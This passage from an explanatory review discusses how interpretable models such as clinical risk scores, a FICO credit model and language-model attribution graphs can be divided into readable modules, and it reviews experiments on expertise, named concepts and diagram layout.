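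Machine-learning experts and people who use models in their own field may also want to see different parts of a system. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an experiment by Zöller and colleagues with 36 people who used software that builds models automatically. Those who used models in their own field gave priority to a *surrogate model*, a simple model that imitates the complicated one, because they wanted an overview of what it did. The machine-learning experts concentrated on the data-processing steps because they needed to know how the software had made the model. A longer list of terms would not have met either group's needs.

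### When help gets in the way

Research on teaching offers much more evidence that beginners and advanced learners need different material. In the *expertise reversal effect*, a teaching method that works better for beginners works worse for people who know more. *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction* (Kalyuga, 2007) reviews research on this effect, which began in the mid-1990s.

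The usual explanation is that working memory is limited. A beginner solving a problem without guidance must hold the details in mind while searching for a method, which leaves little capacity for learning. A worked example removes the search. Someone who already knows the method doesn't need the example, but still has to read it and match it with what they know, which takes up working memory they could have used for the problem.

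Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod pooled this research in a 2025 meta-analysis of 60 studies, with 176 effects and almost 6,000 learners. According to Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, students with little prior knowledge learned more from teaching with a lot of support, by 0.505 standard deviations. Among them, the average student with strong support did better than about 69% of those with weak support. Students with a lot of prior knowledge, by contrast, learned more with less support.

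This is an interaction between expertise and the way information is presented, which is missing from research on model size. But the experiments varied teaching support, not the number of terms in a model. Teaching support is extra material that explains the content, such as a note beside creatinine that says "a waste product removed by the kidneys". A designer can delete that note for physicians without changing any patient's score, but deleting creatinine itself, which is a term, changes the model.

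The effect is therefore no reason to give experts fewer terms, and it doesn't show that they can handle more. It does suggest that a comparison of short and long models should control how much explanation each reader gets. If a long score has a note beside every term, the notes may slow a physician down and may be the only reason a lay reader can manage it. The results would then understate the physician's ability to cope with length and overstate the lay reader's.

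The Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* explains that "expertise" in this research refers to knowledge of a specific task, not to the high-level expertise of a professional. A cardiologist can therefore be an expert on the variables in a stroke score and a beginner at reading its weights. The cardiologist would be better off without the note on creatinine but might benefit from a worked example of how to add up the points. A statistician might need the note but not the example. A designer who sorts readers only into "experts" and "novices" would give both of them the wrong help.

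*I don't know anything about laptops!* (2026) uses an experiment to compare digital product advisors that give no supplementary information with advisors that add performance categories, explanations of a product's attributes, or both. It predicts that novices will find the additions more appropriate, relevant and helpful than experts do, and that experts will find the version without them more appropriate than novices do.

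A study of risk scores could use this design and also vary the number of terms. Physicians and patients would each read a six-term and a twenty-term score, with and without notes, then calculate totals and answer what-if questions. If notes reduced the patients' errors on the long score to the physicians' level, unfamiliar words would have caused the patients' difficulty, and a designer could fix it without removing terms. If patients with notes still did much worse on the long score than on the short one, and physicians did not, the result would support separate limits.

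## How a large model can be divided into parts small enough to read

A designer can also keep every term in a model and limit how many the reader sees at once. The twenty-term stroke score, for example, could open with a short list of headings and give each heading its own page. A *module* is a part of a model that a person can read by itself and that passes only a summary, such as a subtotal, to the rest. A *view* is what the reader sees at one time, either one module or the list of modules. A *per-view limit* caps the number of items in each view but not in the whole model.

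*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) hypothesizes that hierarchies can limit how much a person has to process at one time. If this is right, patients and physicians could use the same long score, and neither would need a shorter model. They might still want it divided into parts of different sizes, since a physician may be able to take in a page of twelve terms that a patient has to read in four pieces.

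### Counting the views

If each view holds at most m items and the model has L levels, it can have up to m^L terms. The number of views is

1 + m + m² + … + m^(L−1)

| Items per view | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 terms in 4 views | 27 terms in 13 views |
| 4 | 16 terms in 5 views | 64 terms in 21 views |
| 7 | 49 terms in 8 views | 343 terms in 57 views |

If each view is limited to four items, two levels can hold 16 terms in five views, with a top view that lists four modules and one view for each module's four terms. A third level raises this to 64 terms in 21 views. The twenty-term score has four terms too many for two levels, but it fits if the top view may list five modules.

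A reader who wants to know about one branch needs only two views (8 items) in the 16-term model and three views (12 items) in the 64-term model, even though the larger model has four times as many terms.

Dividing a model into modules makes a complete reading longer. The 16-term model has 20 items in all, a quarter more, because the names of its four modules count too. The 64-term model has 84, nearly a third more. A per-view limit can help someone who has a question about one part, but it saves no work for someone who has to add up the whole score by hand.

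### Strong links inside, weak links between

A summary can stand in for a module only if the rest of the model can do without the details. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, described systems with this property as *nearly decomposable*: the links inside each part are strong, and the links between parts are weak but not negligible. (This is the Herbert Simon who later studied chess players with Chase.)

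Simon's example is a well-insulated building in which thick walls separate the rooms and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first every cubicle has a different temperature. After a few hours the cubicles within each room have evened out, but the rooms still differ from one another. From then on, one thermometer per room is enough to track the building's temperature. If the walls between rooms were as thin as the partitions, one reading per room would miss much of the temperature variation among the cubicles.

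Simon also used the arithmetic of the table in a parable about two watchmakers. One builds a watch of 1,000 parts from subassemblies of ten, which makes 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 assemblies. The other puts all 1,000 parts together as a single assembly and has to start again after every interruption. If the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred for each part, the second watchmaker needs about 4,000 times as long. The parable explains why complicated things in nature tend to have parts within parts, but it would exaggerate the benefit for readers, because a printed score stays intact when its reader is interrupted.

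Simon believed that most systems in nature are nearly decomposable, but only a tiny fraction of all conceivable systems are, and a fitting algorithm will not favor them unless its designer makes it do so. Simon also noted an exception in economics, where most industries deal mainly with a few others, but consumption has strong links to nearly all of them and needs separate treatment. Age may be a similar exception in medicine, because it can change what many other findings mean for a patient's risk.

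### Dividing the twelve-term score

The invented hospital score with twelve terms in four groups is easy to divide. Each group becomes a module with three terms, and the top view lists four subscores:

total = kidney + circulation + breathing + general state

The 80-year-old patient with raised creatinine, low blood pressure, a fast pulse and fast breathing has subscores of 2, 4, 1 and 2. The total is 9, the same as before, and no view has more than four items.

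The split is exact because numbers can be added in any order. It would be just as exact if the designer had sorted the terms alphabetically and divided the list into four. An additive score therefore always meets the mathematical part of Simon's test, so the designer only needs to check whether the subscores mean anything to the reader.

Suppose low urine output and low blood pressure are more dangerous together than their separate points indicate, so the model adds 3 points when a patient has both. This is an interaction between a kidney term and a circulation term. Two 80-year-old patients show how it affects the subscores.

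| | Kidney | Circulation | General state | Extra points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low urine output, low blood pressure | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 11 |
| Raised creatinine and urea, fast pulse, raised lactate | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 8 |

The two patients have identical subscores, but only the one with a total of 11 is above the threshold of 10. No formula that uses only the subscores can classify both correctly, so anyone who reads only the top view will misjudge one of them.

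The designer can fix this in several ways, each with a drawback. One is to move urine output to the circulation module, where some intensive care specialists would put it anyway, but that module then has four findings and an extra line for the combination. Another is to list the combination as a fifth item in the top view, but the reader then has to open two modules to fill it in. The designer could also give the extra points to every patient whose kidney and circulation subscores are both at least 3. The modules would then interact only through their summaries, as Simon's condition requires, but the second patient would also get 3 extra points and become high-risk, so this would be a different and possibly worse model.

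Twelve terms form 66 pairs, and in 54 of them the two terms are in different modules. A model allowed to use any interaction will probably use some between modules.

### A credit model with ten subscales

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk*, built modules into their model from the start. They developed it for a public challenge from the Fair Isaac Corporation (FICO), an American credit-scoring company. FICO supplied about 10,000 homeowners' applications for a line of credit, with 23 variables on each, and the model had to predict who would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years.

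Their *two-layer additive risk model* divides the 23 variables into ten modules, called subscales, with one to four variables each. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes the model more fully, with a calculation in three steps.

1. Each variable earns points from a short table. An applicant whose "external risk estimate" is below 64 gets 1.799 points, one between 71 and 75 gets 0.269, and one at 81 or above gets −1.094. For variables like this one, where a higher value should mean less risk, the fitting method does not allow the points to rise with the value.

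2. Each subscale adds up its points and turns the sum into a probability of default:

   r_k = σ(b_k + points of the variables in subscale k)

   Here b_k is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts any number into one between 0 and 1.

3. The top layer weights the ten probabilities, adds them and converts the result in the same way:

   r = σ(b + α₁r₁ + α₂r₂ + … + α₁₀r₁₀)

   The weights α cannot be negative, so a worse subscale never improves the final result.

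According to *Causality-based Explanation of Classification Outcomes* (2020), which uses the model as a test case, an applicant counts as a bad risk if r is above 0.5.

Chen and colleagues first fit each subscale separately to predict default from its own variables, then fit the weights of the top layer. Each subscale is therefore a small model in its own right. Within a subscale, the effect of one variable depends on the others because σ flattens out near 0 and 1. The top layer only adds the subscales' weighted outputs before the last conversion. This design gives the model the structure that Simon described.

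The constraint did not reduce accuracy. The two-layer model classified 73.8% of test cases correctly, compared with 73.6% for a version with all 23 variables in a single sum. None of the neural networks or tree-based methods in Chen and colleagues' comparison did better. The result may depend on the data, since nearly all the methods came within a few points of one another. If the risk of default had depended heavily on combinations of variables from different subscales, the division would have lowered accuracy.

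In an online tool, the reader enters the 23 values, sees ten coloured subscales, and clicks on one to open its calculation. Each subscale's calculation uses few variables, though a single variable can have five intervals and three codes for missing data. The ten subscales in the top view exceed both Cowan's limit and Miller's, so a strict per-view limit would require a third level above them.

### Named concepts and folded branches

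Rule sets have a different kind of module, the *named intermediate concept*. A designer can give a combination of inputs a label and use the label in later rules. In an example from *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), set in an invented world of aliens, "windy" means that an alien is "checking the news" or "coughing", and later rules mention only "windy". *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* calls such a concept explicit, and implicit if the same combination keeps recurring without a name.

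Naming a concept saves space only if the rules use the name often enough. Suppose a concept combines d conditions and appears in u rules. Writing it out each time takes d × u conditions, while naming it takes d conditions for the definition plus u mentions of the name. A concept with three conditions that appears in four rules therefore takes 12 items without a name and 7 with one. With two conditions and two rules, the total is 4 either way, and the name gives the reader a new word to learn.

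Rules have an advantage over subscores because a concept passes on only a "yes" or "no", which is all the later rules need. The rule "if kidney trouble and poor circulation, then high risk" is an interaction between two modules, but the model still splits exactly because the rule refers to the concepts and not to their contents. The split fails only if a rule needs a particular condition from inside a concept.

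A decision tree can be divided exactly at any branching point, because a patient who goes down one branch never needs the questions in another. A full tree of depth four has 15 questions. A display could show the top three and collapse the four branches below them, which contain three questions each. That makes five views of three questions, and any one patient passes through two of them. Labelling the collapsed branches is difficult because the answers that lead to a branch ("over 75, low blood pressure") are accurate but don't describe what is inside, while a summary such as "mostly high risk" hides the leaf where the risk is low.

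### Grouping the parts of a language model

Researchers who study large language models face the same problem on a far larger scale. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes a method that breaks a model's internal activity into *features*, units that often respond to a recognisable concept. For a given prompt, the method produces an *attribution graph* that shows which features influenced one another and the model's next word. Even after the method removes unimportant features, a graph often has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of links.

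Ameisen and colleagues group related features into *supernodes* to make the graph readable. In one prompt, the model is completing an acronym, and three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts. The task depends only on the word starting with D, so the three features can form one group. For another prompt, they might need to stay separate. The researchers generally want the features in a group to reinforce one another and to push later features in the same direction.

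Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, apply this grouping to the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In their simplified diagram, a "Dallas" group activates a "Texas" group, which combines with a "say a capital" group to produce "Austin". They tested the grouping by suppressing one group at a time in the original model. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, which is roughly what near-decomposability predicts. Suppressing groups is a better test of the grouping than checking whether the groups look sensible.

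Grouping features by hand takes about one to two hours per graph, and in 2025 Ameisen and colleagues found no automatic method that could replace it. Several automatic methods have appeared since. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2025) run a few related prompts and use fixed rules to sort features by their responses. They tested the method on the Dallas prompt in Gemma 2, a small open model, and compared the resulting groups with ones people had made by hand.

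| Dallas graph | Groups | Features in groups | Features per group | Influence that flows through the groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 5 | 21 | about 4 | 30% |
| Birardi and Paulo | 8 | 458 | about 57 | 53% |

The researchers also weakened the groups for another state and strengthened those for Dallas, Texas and Austin, to see whether the model would answer "Austin". It did so for 40 of 49 states with the automatic groups and 38 with the handmade ones, but for none when they changed random features. Changing the automatic groups therefore redirects the answer about as reliably as changing the handmade ones, and the automatic groups account for more of what the model does. But only the handmade groups come close to a limit of four items per view. A group of 57 features would need three more levels to meet that limit, so most readers will have to trust its label without checking the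 features.

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, give a language model descriptions of the features and ask it to group them, at a cost of between a few cents and about 60 cents per graph. On 100 questions like the one about Dallas, the method found a group for the intermediate step (the state or country) in 97. It has the same trade-off, because the list of groups stays short only if each group holds more features. People had made 6.6 groups of about five features on average, while the automatic method made 8.3 groups of about 26 when it sorted all the features.

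### What a label promises

A reader who doesn't open a module relies on its label, which can suggest that the module covers more than it does. In the hospital score, a kidney subscore of 0 means only that three tests found nothing abnormal, but a reader could take it to mean that the kidneys are healthy. Creatinine comes from muscle, so a frail patient with little muscle can have a normal result despite poor kidney function. "Kidney tests" would be a more accurate label than "kidney function". The label can be even more misleading after variable selection, which may leave the module with only one test.

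Specialists mislabel modules too. When Ameisen and colleagues studied how a model adds numbers, they first labeled one feature "a sum ending in 5". They could check every feature against all two-digit sums, and found that this one was for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". They expect such mistakes to be worse for subjects like harmful requests, where no complete check is possible and one broad label may cover features with different functions. Patel and colleagues report that their automatic labels were too coarse to describe how the model does arithmetic.

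One way to test a label is to see how well someone can make predictions from it. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses one language model to write a label for a group of features and another to predict, from the label alone, how the group will behave. For eight handmade groups, the predicted effects on the next word had an average correlation of 0.81 with the actual effects when a language model wrote the labels, and 0.65 when a human expert did. Because a language model also made the predictions, a label that scores well may still mean little to a person. But designers could run the same test with physicians or patients by showing them the label "circulation" and asking which of ten findings it covers.

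An accurate summary can still leave out a term that matters. To explain a single decision, Chen and colleagues pick the two subscales that contribute most and show the two most important factors from each. For one applicant with a 95.2% risk of default, two of the four factors were "average months in file is 48 or less" and "average months in file is 69 or less". The second follows from the first, so the applicant learns only three separate facts, none of them about the other eight subscales.

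The same rule would mislead a physician using the hospital score. If a patient has raised creatinine and low urine output (5 points together), low blood pressure and raised lactate (5 points together), and confusion (4 points), the explanation would list the four kidney and circulation findings and leave out confusion, even though confusion has more points than any one of those four. Showing the largest single term next to the subscores would prevent this but add one more item to the view.

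Summaries also hide terms that cancel out, such as old age and medication. Arora and colleagues designed their grouping method to keep features with opposite effects apart. With 16 groups, only 0.1% of the pairs within a group had entirely opposite effects, compared with 14.4% for a standard clustering method. Designers of risk scores could do the same, or show positive and negative points separately.

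Some modules cannot be fully inspected. In the credit model, the external risk estimate is the only variable in its subscale, and it is itself a score that someone else calculated from other risk markers. The tool shows how many points the estimate earns, but not how it was calculated.

### Whose categories define the modules

Chen and colleagues took their subscales from the description that came with the data, so they follow the credit industry's categories. One subscale, "Trade Open Time", combines the age of the oldest account, the age of the newest and the average age of all accounts. Lenders call a credit account a "trade", but a borrower could easily take the word to mean buying and selling shares. FICO divides its own scores into five categories with plainer names, such as payment history and amounts owed. FICO's experts gave the two-layer model an award, which suggests that specialists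 found it useful, but borrowers might have preferred the five categories.

This brings back the difference between experts and novices that the per-view limit seemed to avoid. A physician can guess what "circulation" covers, but a patient may not. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* gives "neurological disorder" as an example of a unit that is meaningful to an expert, but a lay reader may not know which diseases it includes.

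With an additive score, the designer can give each audience its own modules. For patients, the twelve terms could form these groups:

- blood tests: creatinine, urea and lactate
- heartbeat and blood pressure: low blood pressure and a fast pulse
- breathing: fast breathing, low blood oxygen and fluid on the lungs
- general condition: age, confusion, low body temperature and low urine output

The 80-year-old patient now has subscores of 2, 4, 1 and 2, and the total is still 9. The physician and the patient can discuss the same score and decision, although each sees the score under different headings.

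The variables in the credit model cannot be regrouped for borrowers without fitting the model again. Each subscale converts its own sum into a probability before the top layer adds the probabilities up, so the result depends on which variables share a subscale. A loan that would have been approved under the old model could be refused under the new one.

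## Experiments on divided and layered presentation

Dividing a model makes each view shorter, but readers have to learn what the labels mean and put the parts back together. Researchers have measured how division helps and hinders readers, using rule sets, logic programs and diagrams. Most of this material is simpler or more artificial than a clinical score, and much of it comes from database and software design, where people have worked with divided models for decades.

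### Rules about aliens

*Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) compared named intermediate concepts with other ways of making a rule set more complicated. The rules described what imaginary aliens like to eat, or which drugs suit their symptoms. For example, an alien might want dairy products or vegetables if it is calm, or if it is grumpy and the weather is rainy. Participants had no prior knowledge of the aliens' tastes, so they had to rely on the rules.

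For each question, people saw three observations about an alien, its rules, and a dictionary that listed which foods are grains, which drugs are antibiotics, and so on. People did three tasks. In the simulation task, they chose a food or drug that the rules would recommend. In the checking task, they judged whether a given recommendation agreed with the rules. In the what-if task, they judged whether that answer would change if one observation were different, such as "anxious" instead of "hoarse".

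Lage and colleagues ran six experiments, one for each of three kinds of complexity in two settings, recipes and medicine. They varied:

- the size of the rule set (2, 5 or 10 lines, with 2 or 5 terms in the output part of each rule)
- the number of intermediate concepts (1, 3 or 5), and whether each had a name and a line of its own or stood written out inside the rules
- how often the relevant conditions appeared in the rules (2 to 5 times)

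Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people online but analysed the answers of only 367. Nearly all the others had failed two rounds of practice questions. Some were probably rushing to get paid, but the researchers also think the tasks were hard for laypeople, since they had designed them for expert users. The results therefore describe people who are fairly good at following logical rules. Many patients might struggle with even the smallest of these rule sets.

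The table gives the estimated change in the time people took to answer. It covers correct answers only.

| Change | Medicine | Recipes |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.2 s | +1.0 s |
| One more term in the output part | +2.4 s | +1.6 s |
| One more intermediate concept | +6.0 s | +5.9 s |
| Concepts written out instead of named | −13.0 s | −7.9 s |
| One more repetition of the conditions | +1.9 s | +0.9 s |
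| What-if task instead of simulation (size experiments) | +21.0 s | +13.7 s |

An intermediate concept added about as much time as five or six extra lines. People were faster when the concepts had no names, although Lage and colleagues had expected names to save time by making the rules shorter. Repetition had a small effect that was not statistically significant. The type of question mattered more than the length of the rule set, since going from two lines to ten added only eight or nine seconds.

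The paper's text and results table are inconsistent about which effects of size are significant. According to the text, extra lines and extra output terms slowed people significantly only in the recipe setting. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, the technical report on the same experiments, gives the exact p-values. For extra lines, they are about 0.00001 in medicine and 0.003 in recipes. For extra terms, they are about 0.00007 in medicine and 0.04 in recipes. Lage and colleagues corrected for the 66 tests in their table, so a p-value must be below about 0.0008 to be significant. By that standard, both effects are significant in medicine and neither is in recipes. The text seems to swap the two settings, here and in three other places. This matters little, because the effects have the same direction and similar sizes in both settings.

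No kind of complexity had a clear effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed, so they probably dealt with harder rule sets by taking longer. In the pilot studies, people under time pressure guessed and made many more mistakes. A physician in a hurry could therefore make more errors with harder rule sets.

An earlier version of the experiments, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, used only the checking task and kept 452 of 600 participants. Participants were slower with named concepts there too, by 15 seconds in recipes and 12 in medicine. But an extra line added 3.3 to 3.8 seconds, about three times as much as in the later experiments, and an extra concept added 4.6 to 8.4. An extra concept therefore added more time than an extra line in both versions, but only about one and a half to two times as much in the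 earlier one, compared with five or six times in the later experiments.

In the medical setting of the earlier experiments, people made more mistakes as the number of lines grew, but fewer as the number of concepts grew. The researchers suggest that new concepts may have forced people to slow down and concentrate. If so, a slower answer doesn't always mean the presentation is worse.

### Why a named concept is not yet a chunk

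These results seem to contradict the chunking argument. If that argument is right, replacing "checking the news or coughing" with the single word "windy" should make the rules easier. Lage and colleagues even call their concepts "cognitive chunks" and refer to Miller's work.

But a chunk in Miller's or Cowan's sense is held in a person's memory, and participants had only seen these concepts on the screen. None of them had previously connected coughing with windy weather. Every question involved a new alien, so people had little chance to get used to a concept. Even Miller's volunteers, who practised one fixed code, gained less than expected. Using aliens made every participant a novice, which was a sensible way to keep prior knowledge out of the results but also removed the knowledge that turns a group of terms into a chunk.

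The rules also stayed on the screen, so people didn't need names to save room in memory. The names didn't save much reading either, because each appeared only twice in the rules. Using a name twice doesn't shorten the rules when the concept has two conditions, as "windy" does.

However, each name added a line for its definition, which came to three lines on average across the experiments. At about one second per line, these lines account for roughly three of the 8 to 13 seconds people lost. In the earlier version, where each line took more than three seconds, they could account for most of the difference. These estimates are rough because a definition the reader needs probably takes longer than a line the reader can skip.

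Lage and colleagues offer two explanations. Separate definitions may make a rule set harder to scan, or people may prefer to find the answer in one long line instead of two short ones. The researchers call for further experiments in which the concepts are more familiar or the rules use them more often.

Until someone runs those experiments, the results apply mainly to readers who are new to the concepts. A patient who has to learn that "circulation" covers low blood pressure, a fast pulse and raised lactate is in much the same position as the people who read about aliens. A name alone is unlikely to help that patient and may add several seconds each time. The results don't show what happens when a physician reads the same word.

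### A concept that people already know

*How does Predicate Invention affect Human Comprehensibility?*, by Schmid, Zeller, Muggleton and colleagues, reports an experiment that is closer to the physician's situation. It used *logic programs*, which are lists of rules from which a computer can derive facts. Some learning systems can shorten such a program by adding a concept of their own, a step called *predicate invention*. The experiment tested whether the added concept also helps human readers.

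Their programs defined four family relations: grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent and ancestor. Adding the concept "parent" shortens the definition of great-grandparent the most. With only "father" and "mother", the program has to list eight combinations, such as the father of a mother of a father, each with three conditions, for a total of 24. With "parent", it needs five conditions, three in the rule for great-grandparent and two to define "parent".

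The participants were 78 cognitive science students who had taken at least one course in the programming language Prolog. Half of the programs each student read contained the added concept. It always had the meaningless label "p1", so students had to recognise for themselves that it meant "parent". The other conditions were named "father" and "mother" for some students and "q1" and "q2" for the rest. Each student answered seven questions about each program, most of them about whether the relation held between two particular people. They also tried to name the relation, either before or after answering.

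Familiar names led to higher average scores on all four problems, but the difference was statistically significant only for "grandfather". The added concept did not help in general. Its clearest benefit was in the great-grandparent program, where it raised scores by about 1.6 points out of seven (p = 0.09) among students who had the abstract labels and tried to name the relation only after answering. Schmid and colleagues had predicted a benefit for this program because "parent" shortened it most, but one borderline result among several combinations of conditions could easily be due to chance.

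Lage and colleagues cite work by Schmid and colleagues as evidence that recognisable intermediate concepts can sometimes reduce the time people need to simulate a program. However, Schmid and colleagues report a benefit in the number of correct answers, not in speed.

Students who recognised a relation understood it better. Those who correctly named "grandparent" averaged 6.6 points, and those who gave a wrong name averaged 5.0. For "ancestor", the figures were 5.8 and 3.1. The chunking argument predicts this pattern, since somebody who recognises a relation can answer from knowledge of families without working through the rules. But students who are good at logic may be better at both naming relations and answering questions about them. Asking students to think of a name first did not generally improve their answers, which counts against the idea that naming itself produces the understanding.

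The two sets of experiments differ in several ways that could explain why named concepts slowed people down in one and may have helped in the other.

| | Aliens | Great-grandparent |
|---|---|---|
| Was the concept familiar? | No | Yes, once recognised |
| Conditions without the concept | 4 (two conditions, used twice) | 24 |
| Conditions with the concept | 4 | 5 |
| Effect of the concept | 8 to 13 seconds slower | Up to 1.6 more correct answers out of 7 |

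Familiarity and the amount of shortening changed together, so the comparison can't show which matters. An experimenter could separate the two by using "parent" where it barely shortens the program and an unfamiliar concept where it shortens the program a lot. If only familiar concepts helped, designers would need different modules for physicians and patients, but the same modules might suit both if shortening a program was enough to help readers.

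Schmid and colleagues also have some evidence about expertise from first trying the material on 16 computer science students with a strong background in logic and Prolog. Thirteen of them answered every question correctly, and neither familiar names nor the added concept made a difference. The problems were so easy for these students that they had little room to improve. About a third of them wrote notes on their sheets, and some of these notes show that they had worked out what "p1" meant before they answered, so they didn't need the designer to supply a meaningful name. Their expertise was in modelling, though, and the problems were about family relationships, which everyone knows well.

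### Street maps for databases

Size is a much more severe problem in database design than in risk scores. An *entity-relationship diagram* has a box for each kind of thing that an organisation keeps records about, such as customers and orders, and lines that show how they are related. *Dealing with Complexity in Information Systems Modeling* (Moody, 2003) cites a survey in which these diagrams averaged 95 boxes for a single application and 536 for a whole company. Moody refers to Miller's seven and concludes that such diagrams exceed human capacity many times over. Designers of interpretable models also infer a limit on reading from a limit on memory. The inference is weak in both cases because the diagram or model stays in view, so readers don't have to remember it.

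Moody's solution is modelled on a street directory, which has a key map of the whole city, detailed maps of each district, and an index of street names. The divided diagram has an overview, a page for each subject area, and an index. A box with a link to another page also appears on that page, in a dotted outline and with the name of the page it belongs to.

The same device could help with the interaction in the hospital score, where low urine output and low blood pressure together add three extra points. The kidney page could repeat the line for low blood pressure in grey, with a reference to the circulation page. The reader would then see both conditions in one place, but the page would be one line longer and the reader might count the blood pressure twice.

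Moody first tried the method in eight organisations and revised it along the way. All the users said the divided diagrams were easier to understand than the ones they had used before, and seven of the eight organisations adopted the method as a company-wide standard. Most of the analysts who drew the diagrams found it saved them work, but a sizeable minority did not, mainly because they had to add and update the cross-references by hand. These are opinions about a new method from people working with its inventor, so they are weak evidence that anyone understood the diagrams better.

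The overview needed the most revision. At first it was the same kind of diagram as the detailed pages and showed every link between subject areas. This proved unworkable, so Moody replaced it with a picture that showed only the most important links. For a risk score, this suggests that the overview may need more care than the modules, and that a complete summary can be worse than a selective one. But a selective summary can leave out the link that matters for a particular patient.

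*Complexity Effects on End User Understanding of Data Models* (Moody, 2002) describes a laboratory experiment that compared ways of presenting a large diagram. People answered questions about the diagram and looked for discrepancies between it and a written list of requirements. Dividing the diagram into parts of manageable size significantly improved performance on both tasks. The second result is especially relevant to interpretable models, because looking for discrepancies resembles a physician checking a model against medical knowledge. However, a data diagram involves no calculation, so its readers never have to add up subscores from several pages, the task where a divided score is likely to do worst.

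### Hiding detail and putting parts back together

Experiments on other kinds of diagrams have not always favoured division. Business process models are flow charts of an organisation's work, for example from an incoming order to its delivery. Designers often fold a group of steps into a single box, a *sub-process*, with its own diagram. Stefan Zugal, Jan Mendling, Hajo Reijers and colleagues found that earlier experiments on divided models had produced contradictory results, from clear benefits to harm. They attribute this to two opposed effects. *Abstraction* helps readers by hiding details they don't need to answer the question, while *fragmentation* hurts them because they have to find the right parts, switch between them, and combine what they contain.

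Which effect is stronger depends on the question. For example, the hospital score with twelve findings in four groups has twelve lines on a single page. Divided into a top view with four headings and four pages of three findings each, it has 16 lines across five views.

| Question | Lines to read on a single page | Lines to read in divided form |
|---|---|---|
| Does the score include anything about breathing? | Up to 12 | Up to 4, in one view |
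| How many points does low urine output add? | Up to 12 | Up to 7, in two views |
| Which finding adds the most points? | 12 | 16, in five views |
| What is this patient's total? | 12 | 16, in five views |

The first two questions show the benefit of hiding detail, while the last two show the drawback of making readers combine separate parts, which is greater than the table suggests. A reader looking for the finding with the most points has to remember the best candidate so far while opening the next page, but could glance back if everything were on a single page. Dividing the presentation can therefore increase the memory load it is meant to reduce.

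The counts also hold only if the reader opens the right page at once. Someone who looks for low urine output under "circulation" reads three lines without finding it. A physician is less likely than a patient to make this mistake, so domain experts should do less needless reading and benefit more from the hidden detail.

Questions about one part favour the divided version, while questions about the whole favour the single page, so an experimenter can make division look good or bad by choosing the questions. An average over both kinds mostly reflects the proportion of each. A useful study of a divided risk score would have to report results for each kind separately, and a designer would have to know which kinds readers will ask.

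The distinction also helps explain the results with aliens. Lage and colleagues deliberately wrote questions that required every concept, so that people could not skip any. The definitions were on the same screen as the rules, so naming the concepts hid nothing, but people still had to look in two places and combine what they found. The experiment therefore measured the burden of fragmentation under conditions where abstraction could not help. Its results are a good guide to what happens when people have to work through a whole divided model, but not to how they use a display where they open only the parts they need.

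Piltaver and colleagues' results with decision trees also fit this pattern, since leaves outside the path mattered most when people had to search the whole tree.

There is little evidence on whether expertise changes the balance between the two effects. Reijers and Mendling tested professional modellers on large process models from practice and concluded that dividing the models into sub-processes appeared to help, but a study of professionals can't show whether beginners would benefit more or less. Moody's field trials involved business users who knew the organisation and analysts who knew the notation. The users all agreed, while the analysts were divided, but the users were judging how easy the diagrams were to read and the analysts were judging how much work they were to draw.

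### One large view, better arranged

Designers can sometimes make a long model easier to read without dividing it. Yuan, Nov and Bertini (2021), in *Visualizing Rule Sets*, used a set of 18 rules with eight variables and up to three conditions per rule. Rule sets usually appear as lines of text, in which the same variable can come first in one rule and last in another. The alternative is a table with a column for each variable, so the reader can scan down a column to find every rule that mentions that variable. Two further versions kept the columns. One replaced the words "low", "medium" and "high" with small coloured cells, and the other combined the cells with words.

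The analysis covered 303 people, who each saw one version. In one task, they worked out what the rules would most often predict for a person with certain values. With plain text, this took a little over 40 seconds on average. Putting the variables into columns saved about 18 seconds, and colouring the cells saved at most one second more. In the other task, people looked for what the rules for high-risk or low-risk cases had in common. Columns alone saved about 7 seconds out of 40, and columns with coloured cells saved 11.

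Accuracy hardly differed between the versions, and in the first task it was close to 100% in all of them. People can therefore answer such questions about 18 rules, far more than Miller's seven, when they can see the rules. The gain from better columns was also large compared with the effects of size that Lage and colleagues measured, where eight fewer lines saved eight or nine seconds. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different rules and tasks, but it suggests that a designer should try a better layout before removing terms that make the model more accurate.

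Columns avoid fragmentation because the reader never has to leave the page. But they take up more space, and the conditions of one rule can end up far apart. If there are more variables than fit across a page, the designer still has to divide the model. The twelve-term hospital score is small enough to stay on one page with a heading above each group. Readers would then get the benefit of the groups without having to open anything, though they would still see every line.

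Yuan and colleagues also found a problem that would affect any test with domain experts. Their rules came from diabetes data, with variables such as age and body mass index. In a pilot study, people could guess the right answers from what they knew about diabetes, and paid little attention to the rules. The researchers therefore renamed the variables after minerals such as zinc and calcium, and replaced diabetes with an invented disease.

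A physician in a simulation task could do the same thing. Asked whether a score puts a confused 80-year-old with low blood pressure at high risk, the physician may correctly answer "yes" without reading the score, and would then appear better able to cope with a long model. Renaming the variables would prevent this, but it would also destroy the physician's chunks. A better solution is to include cases where the model disagrees with medical common sense, for example by deliberately misplacing a weight in the score, because only a reader who has followed the model would get those cases right.

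### Letting readers choose the level of detail

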